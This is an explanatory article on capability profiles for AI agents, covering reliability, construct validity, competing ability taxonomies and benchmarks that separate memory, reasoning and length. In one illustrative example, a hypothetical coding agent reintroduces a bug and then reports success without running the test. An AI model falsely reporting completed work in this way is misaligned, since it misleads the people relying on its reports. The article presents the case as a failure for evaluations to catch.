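# Capability profiles for AI agents: measuring reasoning, memory, parallelisation and other abilities separately, and testing whether the scores are valid

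## What a capability profile is and what it claims

A capability profile describes an AI agent by scoring several abilities separately, such as reasoning and memory, instead of giving one overall score. Most public comparisons of AI systems give each system a single number, usually the share of test questions it answers correctly. People use profiles when they need more detail than that number provides, such as when a firm wants to know whether a system suits a particular job or a developer wants to find the weakness behind a series of failures. Capability measurement also matters to regulators. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act counts a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and that the Act lists benchmarks among the tools for judging them.

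A capability profile covers what an agent can do, not what it tends to do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, treats tendencies such as risk-taking as a separate subject. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a profile made up mostly of tendencies, including suggestibility and calibration (the match between an agent's confidence and its accuracy).

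### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps. On its own, the model takes in text, produces text and stops. The software around it, called the scaffold, consists of prompts, tools, a memory store and a control loop. In a coding agent, the scaffold gives the model a bug description, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output to the model and determines when the work is over. Many engineers call this software a harness, and some use the two words for different parts of it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, says that usage has not settled.

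A profile therefore describes the whole agent, not the model alone. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because developers often keep its inner workings secret and because a test of the bare model would not represent the product in use. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its scaffold, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator.

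A benchmark is a set of items with a rule for scoring them. An item is a single task or question, such as a multiple-choice question or a programming task that takes hours. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls one attempt at an item a "trial", since an agent may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. The simplest benchmark score is the share of items passed, a number from 0 to 1.

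### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A scores 0.9 on a reasoning benchmark and 0.5 on a memory benchmark, agent B scores 0.5 on reasoning and 0.9 on memory, and agent C scores 0.7 on both. All three average 0.7, so a leaderboard of averages would show a three-way tie.

Suppose a job depends heavily on memory, such as following a client's case over several months. One way to account for this is to weight each ability by its importance to the job. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, obtained such weights by asking 410 employees to divide 100 points among the five abilities they thought most essential to each of their main activities. If memory has a weight of 0.8 and reasoning 0.2, agent A's weighted score is 0.58 and agent B's is 0.82.

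A weighted average still lets a strength make up for a weakness, but in some jobs every step has to succeed. If such a job has one reasoning step and four memory steps, and each score is the chance of getting one step of that kind right, independently of the others, the chances multiply. Agent A then finishes the job 6% of the time (0.9 × 0.5⁴) and agent B 33% of the time (0.5 × 0.9⁴).

| Agent | Reasoning | Memory | Plain average | Memory weighted 0.8 | All five steps succeed |
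|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Published totals can hide gaps just as large. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems on ten abilities worth ten points each and adds up the points. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, received 57 out of 100, with full marks in mathematics and none in storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding the scores because excellent performance in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another.

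But Agents A and B are more lopsided than the real systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled. The six models, from Google and OpenAI, had profiles of nearly the same shape, strong on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak on planning and on reasoning about objects. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed most clearly from the others in planning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model a single capability score, which predicts results on individual benchmarks well, although the paper also reports that some models specialise. Benchmark scores do mostly rise and fall together, and the case for a profile is weaker if agents rank in much the same order on every ability.

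### What a score of 0.9 means

The scores do not establish that agent A is better at reasoning than at memory, because the memory items may have been harder. Prunty and colleagues use the analogy of a high jumper who has cleared the bar in 85% of all attempts. That percentage does little to predict the next jump unless we also know how high the bar was. A jumper who can clear at most two metres will fail at three.

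Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, puts ability and difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, with one ability, the chance of success on an item is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent's chance of success on an item depends only on the gap between the agent's ability and the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 0.5. An agent with an ability of 1 has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73, on an item of difficulty 0, and a chance of 0.12 on an item of difficulty 3.

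The formula can also be used to infer ability from a score. If all the items in a benchmark were equally difficult, a score of 0.9 would place the agent's ability 2.2 units above that difficulty, and a score of 0.5 would place it level with the difficulty. Agent A's two scores could therefore come from equal abilities if the memory items were 2.2 units harder than the reasoning items. Comparing A with B on each benchmark is safer because both agents faced the same items. A is 2.2 units ahead on reasoning and 2.2 units behind on memory, however difficult the items were.

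Testers need a common scale to compare scores for different abilities within one profile. Burnell and colleagues propose basing it on human performance. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report for each ability the percentage of the sample that the AI system outperforms.

### The three claims behind a profile

Anyone who publishes a capability profile claims three things: that each score is repeatable, that each score measures the ability it is named after, and that different scores measure different abilities. One claim can be true while another is false. For example, a "memory" benchmark full of hard arithmetic could give the same result every time but measure arithmetic rather than memory.

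Reliability measures how repeatable a score is, as the share of its variation that is not measurement error. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines classical test theory as treating an observed score as the sum of a true score and an independent random error. Across a group of agents, reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. If the true scores have a variance of 0.04 and the errors a variance of 0.01, reliability is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.80. Averaging four independent runs cuts the error variance to 0.0025 and raises reliability to 0.94.

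Error matters particularly with agents because a small slip early in a task can affect everything that follows. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a test in which the same coding agent went through 32 test points five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. But its overall quality index hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Many developers publish a score from only one run, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) criticises because readers can't tell whether the result would repeat.

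*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for one agent on 87 tasks, close to a quarter of the variation in recorded scores came from which run was recorded. This shows how much a single pass or fail can depend on chance. The calculation divides up the variation among tasks, so it does not measure how reliable a ranking of agents is.

This noise affects the scores in a profile more than a total score, because each ability is tested with only some of the items. If an agent passes half of its items and the results are independent of each other, the standard error of its score is 0.05 with 100 items and 0.11 with 20. Agent A's gap of 0.4 would stand out from the noise with either number of items, but a gap of 0.1 would not stand out with 20 items per ability.

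### Whether a score deserves its name

Testers cannot measure an agent's reasoning ability directly, the way they can measure a person's height. They have to infer it from test results. Psychologists call an ability that a test is meant to measure in this way a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account, and it covers cases where there is no outside standard to check a test against.

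Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing the predictions that follow from a test's name. They imagined a test of proneness to anxiety whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation might instead arise because the test measures academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with other people's ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety but fits ambition poorly. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations a nomological network, and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in that network.

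On this view validity comes in degrees, and testers can sometimes put bounds on it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a supposed creativity test that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with creative problem-solving in a laboratory suggests that at least 36% does reflect creativity, which puts the share between 36% and 84%.

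Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, contrasts it with the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, on which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers that standard too demanding for language models at present, because researchers have traced only fairly narrow behaviours to identifiable parts of a model. The looser standard can still rule out some scores as invalid. For instance, if an agent saw the test items in training, a high "reasoning" score may come from memorised answers, in which case it will not predict success on new reasoning problems.

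### Whether two scores differ in more than name

A reasoning score and a memory score could both be repeatable and still measure the same ability. To check for this, researchers measure how the two scores correlate across a population of agents. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when agents that score above average on one test also tend to score above average on the other. For example, if five agents have reasoning scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and memory scores, in the same order, of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, then r is 0.8. Its square, 0.64, is the proportion of the variance in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other would account for.

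Kearns applies this reasoning to mathematics. If the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other. Their scores should also correlate more with each other than with scores on a geography or history quiz. If all the benchmarks correlate equally with one another, the scores don't support a distinction between mathematical ability and a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

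Profiles can be very uneven even when the correlation is high. If every agent's memory score were exactly 0.3 below its reasoning score, each profile would show the same dip and r would be 1. A buyer who already had the reasoning scores would learn from the memory scores what level of memory to expect, but nothing new about which agent to choose. Prunty and colleagues found profiles with similar shapes, which suggests something like this pattern.

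Correlations also depend on which agents are in the population. Kearns advises caution with AI models because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, the field changes quickly, and model size affects performance on most tasks at once. A correlation between two scores may therefore reflect the mix of large and small models in the sample.

### From Spearman's general factor to broad abilities

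Psychologists met the same difficulty in testing people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor, g, to explain this pattern. Later researchers allowed for a general factor but added more specific abilities beneath it. The best-known result is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

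CHC theory arranges human abilities in three layers. Freiesleben describes narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, broad abilities in the middle and the general factor at the top. Reasoning is in the middle layer, alongside working memory, processing speed, visual processing and long-term retrieval. Under the theory, the broad abilities should correlate because they share a general factor. A positive correlation between reasoning and memory therefore doesn't prove that they are one ability. That depends on how much variation the general factor leaves unexplained.

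It is unclear whether the hierarchy applies to AI. Freiesleben argues for starting with CHC theory, because people will read a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, and revising the theory where AI results contradict it. Prunty and colleagues point out that human tests assume the test-taker already has the basic capacities that adults share, but an AI system may lack them. For example, an employer can assume that a job applicant understands object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. In the six AI systems, object permanence scored lowest of the eight abilities.

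## Choosing the dimensions

Researchers take the dimensions of a capability profile mainly from the psychology of human abilities or from the parts that make up an agent. Some instead rate each test item's demands on 18 scales, or derive the dimensions from correlations among benchmark scores. A profile can't show a weakness in an ability it leaves out, and two profiles may use the same word, such as "memory", for quite different abilities.

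### Ten domains from human intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. The paper takes its dimensions from CHC theory, which is based on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory.

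The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote the paper, had previously listed 16 broad human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten AGI domains back to that list and notes that they leave out six physical or sensory abilities. "General knowledge" combines two of the remaining abilities, while long-term storage and retrieval is split into two domains.

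The table shows how each domain's ten points are divided, with the scores of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, and GPT-5.

| Domain | Parts and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words (1), reading (3), writing (3), English usage (3) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
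| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction (2), induction (4), theory of mind (2), planning (1), adaptation (1) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text (2), sound (2), images and video (4), combinations (2) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations (4), stories and events (3), exact recall (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency (6), avoiding invented facts (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception (4), generation (3), reasoning (2), scanning (1) | 0 | 4 |
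| Auditory processing | Speech recognition (4), voice (3), speech sounds, rhythm, music (1 each) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten simple timed tasks (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The tests vary widely. For common sense, a system has to exceed 85% on PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical situations, and 80% on a benchmark of ordinary moral judgement, without using a search engine. For science, it earns the full two points by getting the top mark in American Advanced Placement exams in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. The adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the system must work out an unstated rule from feedback on its choices. To test memory storage, a tester might ask for an address mentioned earlier in the day. To test whether the system invents facts, the tester might ask about Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never campaigned.

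*A Definition of AGI* therefore specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset. Where it names a dataset, it usually treats a good score as necessary but not sufficient, and it lets people grade systems themselves with the best tests available. This makes the definition harder to game, but different graders can reach different totals. The published total for GPT-5 has also changed slightly, from 58% in an earlier version of the paper, as quoted in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, to 57% in the current version.

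GPT-5 lost 43 points, 22 of them in the three memory domains. Its four points for retrieval all came from fluency tasks, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and it earned none for avoiding invented facts. These weaknesses lower the total more when the list splits memory into more domains. Merging the three memory domains into one and weighting all eight domains equally would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 65, but GPT-4's only from 27 to about 29.

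*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, counts it as a strength that psychologists' CHC theory fixed the ten domains in advance, because developers can't drop the domains in which their system did badly. But the framework separates the theory's origin from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them. The evidence for CHC theory in humans doesn't support those decisions.

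The profile is also out of date. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared a much later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, with researchers' proposed tests of general intelligence, and reported that some of the proposed dimensions had no direct results for it. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but it is a 2025 model, and current agents may do better.

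### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also start from human psychology, but they draw on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought, rather than on one theory of test scores. They consider earlier efforts, among them *A Definition of AGI*, too narrow in coverage and too weak in their comparisons with people. Their taxonomy has eight basic faculties:

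- perception, which extracts information from the senses or from text
- generation, which produces text, speech or actions
- attention, which focuses limited resources on what matters
- learning, which acquires new knowledge and skills
- memory, which stores and retrieves information over time
- reasoning, which draws valid conclusions
- metacognition, which covers a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its control over it
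- executive functions, which direct behaviour towards goals and include planning and the suppression of habitual responses

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Solving a problem, for instance, requires perception to understand it, memory to recall relevant facts, and planning to order the steps.

Some boundaries between faculties are matters of judgement. Burnell and colleagues list mathematics under both reasoning and problem solving. They note that many psychologists count selective attention as an executive function, and that some count metacognitive control as one too. They recommend measuring speed on every kind of task, although it is not a faculty, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

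The evaluation protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system tasks that each isolate one ability. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have trained on them, and should vary in difficulty and format. An outside party should check both the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks to the human sample, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, they rank the system against that sample on each faculty.

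Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness. Most people would fail this standard too. If the ten faculties were unrelated in humans, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all ten. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, one person in 11 would. A system can therefore score below the median on some faculty and still have a more even profile than a typical person.

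The paper's three profiles are all hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say that good benchmarks exist for parts of the taxonomy, such as perception and world knowledge, but that there are large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also say that nobody has yet established how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

### Five criteria from the parts of an agent

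A developer whose agent has failed a task wants to know which part to repair, but a human faculty such as "attention" may not correspond to any part of the software. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) start instead from four components that they find in most agents: control flow, memory, tools and planning. They assign one criterion to each component and add a fifth for monitoring the whole run, which they believe most current agents lack.

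They score the agent's trajectory, meaning everything it does and observes during a task. For a system s and a task u, the profile is

D(s, u) = (C, T, M, A, Mc)

where each entry runs from 0 to 1. The system's overall profile is the average of D over a set of tasks. The entries are:

- **Context sensitivity (C)**, for control flow. The agent should respond to relevant changes in a task and ignore irrelevant ones. An agent that runs the same long procedure on an easy question as on a hard one does badly.
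- **Temporal continuity (T)**, for memory. The agent should keep a consistent account of events, update it when something changes, and notice contradictions.
- **Multimodal coordination (M)**, for tools. The agent should combine information from several tools or kinds of input.
- **Adaptive interaction (A)**, for planning. The agent should change its strategy after a failure within the same session.
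- **Metacognitive monitoring (Mc)**, for the added layer. The agent should estimate what it does not know and use that estimate to steer the run.

Each criterion has a perturbation test, in which the tester changes one thing about a task and compares the agent's behaviour with and without the change. To test temporal continuity, the tester inserts facts that contradict later information, or puts more steps between a fact and its use. To test adaptive interaction, the tester plants different kinds of error in the tools' outputs and checks whether the agent reacts differently to each. The tests of monitoring include tasks with no solution.

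Upreti and colleagues suggest scoring context sensitivity with two rates, one for staying stable under irrelevant edits and one for changing under relevant edits. Both are necessary, because an agent that never changed its behaviour would get a perfect score for stability. For coordination, they suggest measuring the relative gain from using all channels together instead of the best single channel. If an agent solves 50% of tasks with its best single tool and 60% with all of them, the gain is 20%. If it solves 50% either way, the gain is zero and the measure shows no coordination, even if the agent called many tools.

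Upreti and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to fix a failing test. The agent finds a wrong comparison sign and corrects it, but the test then fails for a different reason. While editing the file again, the agent restores the original mistake, then reports success without running the test. A pass-or-fail benchmark would record only a failure, and a grader judging each step separately might find every step reasonable. Upreti and colleagues count the restored mistake against memory and planning, and the unchecked report against control flow and planning.

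The example also shows a problem with the scheme, because one slip lowers two or three scores. Upreti and colleagues accept that their criteria overlap, and that a developer cannot tell from a low memory score whether the agent stored information badly or looked it up badly. They propose measurements but leave the empirical benchmark to future work, and their profiles of typical kinds of agent are illustrative estimates. Their central hypothesis is that agents with equal overall scores will have different profiles, and that the differences will predict which failures occur in use. Testing it would require matched agents, unseen perturbations and repeated runs.

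### Where the lists agree

The table sets the ten CHC-based domains beside DeepMind's faculties and the five agent criteria.

| Ability | CHC-based domains | DeepMind faculties | Agent criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning | No separate criterion |
| Planning | One point within reasoning | Part of executive functions | Adaptive interaction |
| Working memory | A domain of its own | Part of executive functions | Part of temporal continuity |
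| Longer-term memory | Storage and retrieval | Memory | Temporal continuity |
| Learning from experience | Part of memory storage | Learning | Adaptive interaction, within a session |
| Factual knowledge | General knowledge | Part of memory | None |
| Perception | Visual and auditory processing | Perception | Only as part of coordination |
| Tool use | None | Part of generation | Multimodal coordination |
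| Self-monitoring | None | Metacognition | Metacognitive monitoring |
| Social understanding | Theory of mind, within reasoning | Social cognition | None |
| Speed | A domain of its own | Measured on all tasks, not a faculty | None |
| Parallelisation | None | None | None |

Planning and some kind of memory appear in all three lists, but planning counts for one point in 100 in the CHC-based list and for a fifth of the profile in the third. What counts as memory varies even more. If an agent knows the capital of France from its training, that is general knowledge in the CHC-based list and memory in DeepMind's, and it has no place in the third. If the agent can repeat an address that its user mentioned yesterday, the CHC-based list counts that as memory storage and DeepMind's as episodic memory, the memory of particular events. An agent with vast knowledge that forgets every conversation when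 it ends would score well on much of DeepMind's memory faculty but get nothing for storage in the CHC-based list.

The lists also differ over aids to memory. Many agents make up for a lack of lasting memory with a long context window (the text a model can take in at once), and for unreliable recall with a search tool. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and holds that they hide the underlying weakness. Upreti and colleagues treat the context window, the search system and any permanent store as the agent's memory, and ask how well the agent uses them. Burnell and colleagues would test a system with its built-in tools, but they concede that if it can look up a historical event, the test no longer measures what it remembers. Two testers could therefore give the same agent very different memory scores, each correct under the tester's own definition. A published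 profile needs to state whether these aids were available.

None of the lists includes parallelisation, the ability to find independent parts of a task, run them at the same time and combine the results. Some entries cover related abilities. DeepMind's problem-solving faculty includes breaking a problem into sub-goals, and its attention faculty includes how much a system can focus on at once. The speed domain covers only simple tasks such as copying text. An agent could get full marks on all three lists while carrying out ten independent searches one after another. The two psychological lists describe what a single person can do, which may explain the omission. That explanation doesn't apply to Upreti and colleagues, who leave systems of several agents to later work.

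### Whether human categories fit AI systems

The main objection to borrowing dimensions from psychology is that CHC theory describes how people differ from one another. AI systems learn in a different way and have different parts, so their scores may group differently. Tom Sühr and colleagues argue for AI-specific tests in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), which Freiesleben cites.

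A single category of human ability can combine tasks an AI does well with tasks it cannot do. In working memory, GPT-4 earned full marks for remembering text and none for remembering sounds or images. *A Definition of AGI* reports that GPT-4 could not perceive images or sound, so its working memory score of 2 out of 10 reflects missing senses as much as poor memory. Prunty and colleagues raised this problem about human tests, which depend on basic capacities that an AI may lack.

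AI systems may also have abilities that no list of human abilities includes. Burnell and colleagues added "text perception" to their taxonomy because a language model takes in text directly, while people need sight or touch to read it. They also point out that some AI systems can sense distances by laser and that some generate images directly. *A Definition of AGI* divides memory into short-term and long-term mechanisms, but Burnell and colleagues do not, because those mechanisms belong to the human brain and an AI system may work differently.

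Those who use human categories have several replies. *A Definition of AGI* argues that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition has to start with them. Burnell and colleagues say that their taxonomy covers what a system can accomplish and makes no assumption about how. They think parts of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to AI, and they call the taxonomy a starting point. Freiesleben's argument from the everyday meaning of words such as "reasoning" is another reply.

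These replies are convincing when the purpose is to compare AI with people. If the question is whether a system can do everything an educated adult can, human abilities are the right list by definition, and it does not matter how scores group among AI systems. The replies are weaker when the purpose is to predict or repair an agent's failures. A developer who reads a low working memory score as one underlying fault assumes that the skills it covers form a single ability in that agent, and GPT-4's result shows that they may not.

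Starting from an agent's components avoids relying on human test scores, but a component is not the same as an ability. Upreti and colleagues point out that an agent with a good memory store will still do badly if it fails to reconcile new information with what it has stored. Real agents also mix prompts, stores and control code in ways that blur the four components. Upreti and colleagues chose their criteria partly because cognitive science makes a similar division, so their list is not wholly independent of human psychology.

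### Stating the expected relations in advance

Researchers can check a list of dimensions from any source by predicting how the scores should relate and comparing those predictions with the results. In March 2026, Freiesleben proposed a four-step procedure for this, based on Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks.

Researchers first write down the network. For reasoning, they would list and weight its component tasks, such as continuing a sequence, judging a logical argument and solving a search problem with several steps. They would also state how reasoning should relate to other abilities. In Freiesleben's example, it should correlate positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence. Writing this down before building any benchmark helps researchers avoid leaving out part of the ability, which can easily happen if they use whatever test data they have.

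The second step is to build a benchmark for each narrow task. Its items should represent the task fairly, and the tested models should not have been trained on them. Its scores should agree with those of other benchmarks for the same task. If a firm will use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the scores should also predict how well a model does that job.

Researchers then combine each model's task scores into one score per ability, and compare the correlations between abilities across many models with the predictions. The last step is to explain any mismatch. Suppose that, across 40 models, reasoning correlates 0.8 with working memory, as predicted, but also 0.7 with emotional intelligence, which was not predicted. The emotional intelligence test might consist of long puzzles that reward reasoning, or the prediction might be wrong for AI, for instance because larger models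 are better at both. If rewriting the test with short, simple questions brought the correlation close to zero, the original test was probably at fault.

Results alone rarely show whether the test or the theory is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and Willard Quine, who argued that an experiment always tests several assumptions together. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers have only begun to validate their tests carefully. Changing the theory also has a drawback, because it changes what the construct means. Two researchers with different networks mean different things by "reasoning", even if they use the same test.

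That flexibility is also the procedure's weak point, because a researcher who can revise either the test or the theory can make almost any result fit. Writing the predictions down first doesn't prevent this, but it lets others see what changed. The prediction that reasoning and emotional intelligence are unrelated may well be one of the first to fail, because benchmark scores mostly rise and fall together.

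Freiesleben describes the procedure but does not carry it out. Researchers can give the same model hundreds of different tests, a practical advantage over psychology, where no human volunteer would sit through so many. But the published profiles are far too few for such a check. *A Definition of AGI* contains two, and with only two systems, any two scores that both rise from one to the other have a correlation of exactly 1. Burnell and colleagues and Upreti and colleagues each published a framework without any measured profiles.

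## Building tasks that tax reasoning or memory separately

An agent that gives a wrong answer about a long case file may have lost a fact, drawn a bad conclusion from facts it still had, or run out of space for its answer. The wrong answer alone rarely shows which. To separate these causes, researchers write programs that generate new test items and let the tester adjust the demands on memory, reasoning and answer length separately.

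### The factorial method

In a factorial design, the tester picks several demands, sets each at two or more levels, and runs the agent on every combination. Suppose a generator controls how many facts an agent has to remember and how many reasoning steps it has to take. An imaginary agent might have these success rates:

| | One reasoning step | Four reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts | 95% | 90% |
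| Eight facts | 40% | 35% |

This agent's score falls by 55 percentage points when it has to remember more facts, whatever the number of steps, but by only 5 when it has to take more steps. Memory is therefore its main limit on these tasks.

Another agent might score 95% on the easiest combination, 90% when only one demand is high, and 30% when both are. Each demand alone lowers its score by 5 points, but together they lower it by 65. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one demand depends on the level of the other. A profile with one number for each demand would leave that out.

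With more difficulty levels, the tester can look for the level at which the agent succeeds half the time. In item response theory, this is where ability equals difficulty. The result is in the task's own units, so the tester can report, for example, that an agent fails half the time when it has to follow about 100 statements.

### Length, difficulty and distraction in CogniLoad

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to logic puzzles. Each puzzle first describes several people, such as by the colour of their socks and the music they last heard. A series of statements then changes these details. For example, everyone wearing green socks might switch to electronic music. The model has to apply the statements in order and then answer a question about one person.

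The generator has three settings:

- **Length** is the number of statements: 20, 50, 100 or 250.
- **Intrinsic difficulty** runs from 1 to 10. It sets how many details each person has, and with them the number of people, the number of possible values and the complexity of the statements.
- **Relevant share** is the percentage of statements that change the person in the question, from 5% to 95%. The other statements look similar but change other people.

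These settings give 140 combinations. Kaiser and colleagues ran 13 models on 100 puzzles per combination, and nine others, mostly commercial, on ten puzzles per combination. All 22 date from 2025 or earlier. The table shows four of the models, with each success rate averaged over the other two settings.

| Model | 20 statements | 250 statements | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 10 | Length at 50% success | Difficulty at 50% success |
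|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 76% | 100% | 82% | 383 | 14.8 |
| o3 | 99% | 68% | 96% | 80% | 357 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 97% | 27% | 88% | 48% | 105 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89% | 27% | 82% | 36% | 70 | 5.1 |

Length did the most damage. At 250 statements, only GPT-5 and o3 (an earlier OpenAI model) solved more than half the puzzles.

The last two columns come from a curve fitted to each model's results. It has the same form as the item response formula, with z in place of the gap between ability and difficulty:

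z = a + b × difficulty + c × log₁₀(length) + e × share + f × share²

Kaiser and colleagues find the length at 50% success by setting z to zero, holding difficulty and relevant share at their averages, and solving for length. For GPT-5, c is −5.11, so each doubling of length lowers z by about 1.54. The curve predicts 50% success at 383 statements and 18% at 766.

Those figures for GPT-5 are extrapolations, since no puzzle had more than 250 statements or a difficulty above 10. Such extrapolations can mislead. The difficulty column, for example, puts o3 well ahead of GPT-5, although GPT-5 did at least as well at every difficulty tested.

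The two thresholds also share much of their information because they come from the same equation. Any model that solves more than half of the puzzles at average settings will have an above-average threshold for both length and difficulty, so agreement between the two columns is weak evidence that a single ability produces both. How steeply performance declines along each setting is a better indicator of a model's particular weaknesses.

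A decline with length can also have a cause other than reasoning or memory. The tests limited each puzzle and its answer to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At 250 statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of space on 268 of 350 puzzles. In a follow-up with 25 models, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, split accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = share of answers finished × share of finished answers that are correct

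Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 77% of its answers and got 97% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 75%. OpenAI's o4-mini finished 98% and got 78% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 76%. Their scores are almost the same, but a larger output limit might help Gemini a lot and o4-mini hardly at all.

The third setting produced a U-shaped curve, with most models doing worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant. GPT-5 scored 97% at the lowest relevant share, 89% in the middle and 91% at the highest. In a puzzle of 100 statements, raising the share from 5% to 95% removes 90 distractions but adds 90 changes for the model to follow. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that the U-shape reflects this trade-off. The generator can set the relevant share independently of length and difficulty, but it can't reduce distraction without adding relevant work.

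### Logical depth in seqBench

Longer CogniLoad puzzles require more reasoning but also contain more text. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) keeps the amount of text roughly constant by using mazes of a fixed size. The model reads sentences about rooms, doors and keys, and has to write out the actions that take one character to another. Some doors need a key from elsewhere in the maze. Logical depth is the number of actions in the correct solution.

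The generator builds a maze, works backwards from the goal to place keys and locked doors, and records the resulting depth rather than setting it directly. Ramezanali and colleagues then selected 40 mazes at each depth, all with a grid of 40 by 40 rooms, two keys and no distracting facts. Each model tried each maze five times.

Success fell roughly exponentially with depth:

P(success) = exp(−L / L₀)

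Here L is the depth, and L₀ is the depth at which a given model's success falls to 37%. L₀ ranged from 85.7 actions for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. On this curve, Gemini 2.5 Flash solves half the mazes at a depth of 59 actions. GPT-5, released as the paper was being finished, showed the same kind of decline.

A constant risk of error at each step would produce an exponential curve. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chance of getting each step right would then be exp(−1/85.7), or 98.8%. But Ramezanali and colleagues found that the risk varied with the length of the maze. A mistake at an early step, such as the fifth, was much more likely in an 80-step maze than in a 20-step one. The length of the whole problem seems to affect a model's work from the start, so L₀ summarises results and doesn't measure reliability per step.

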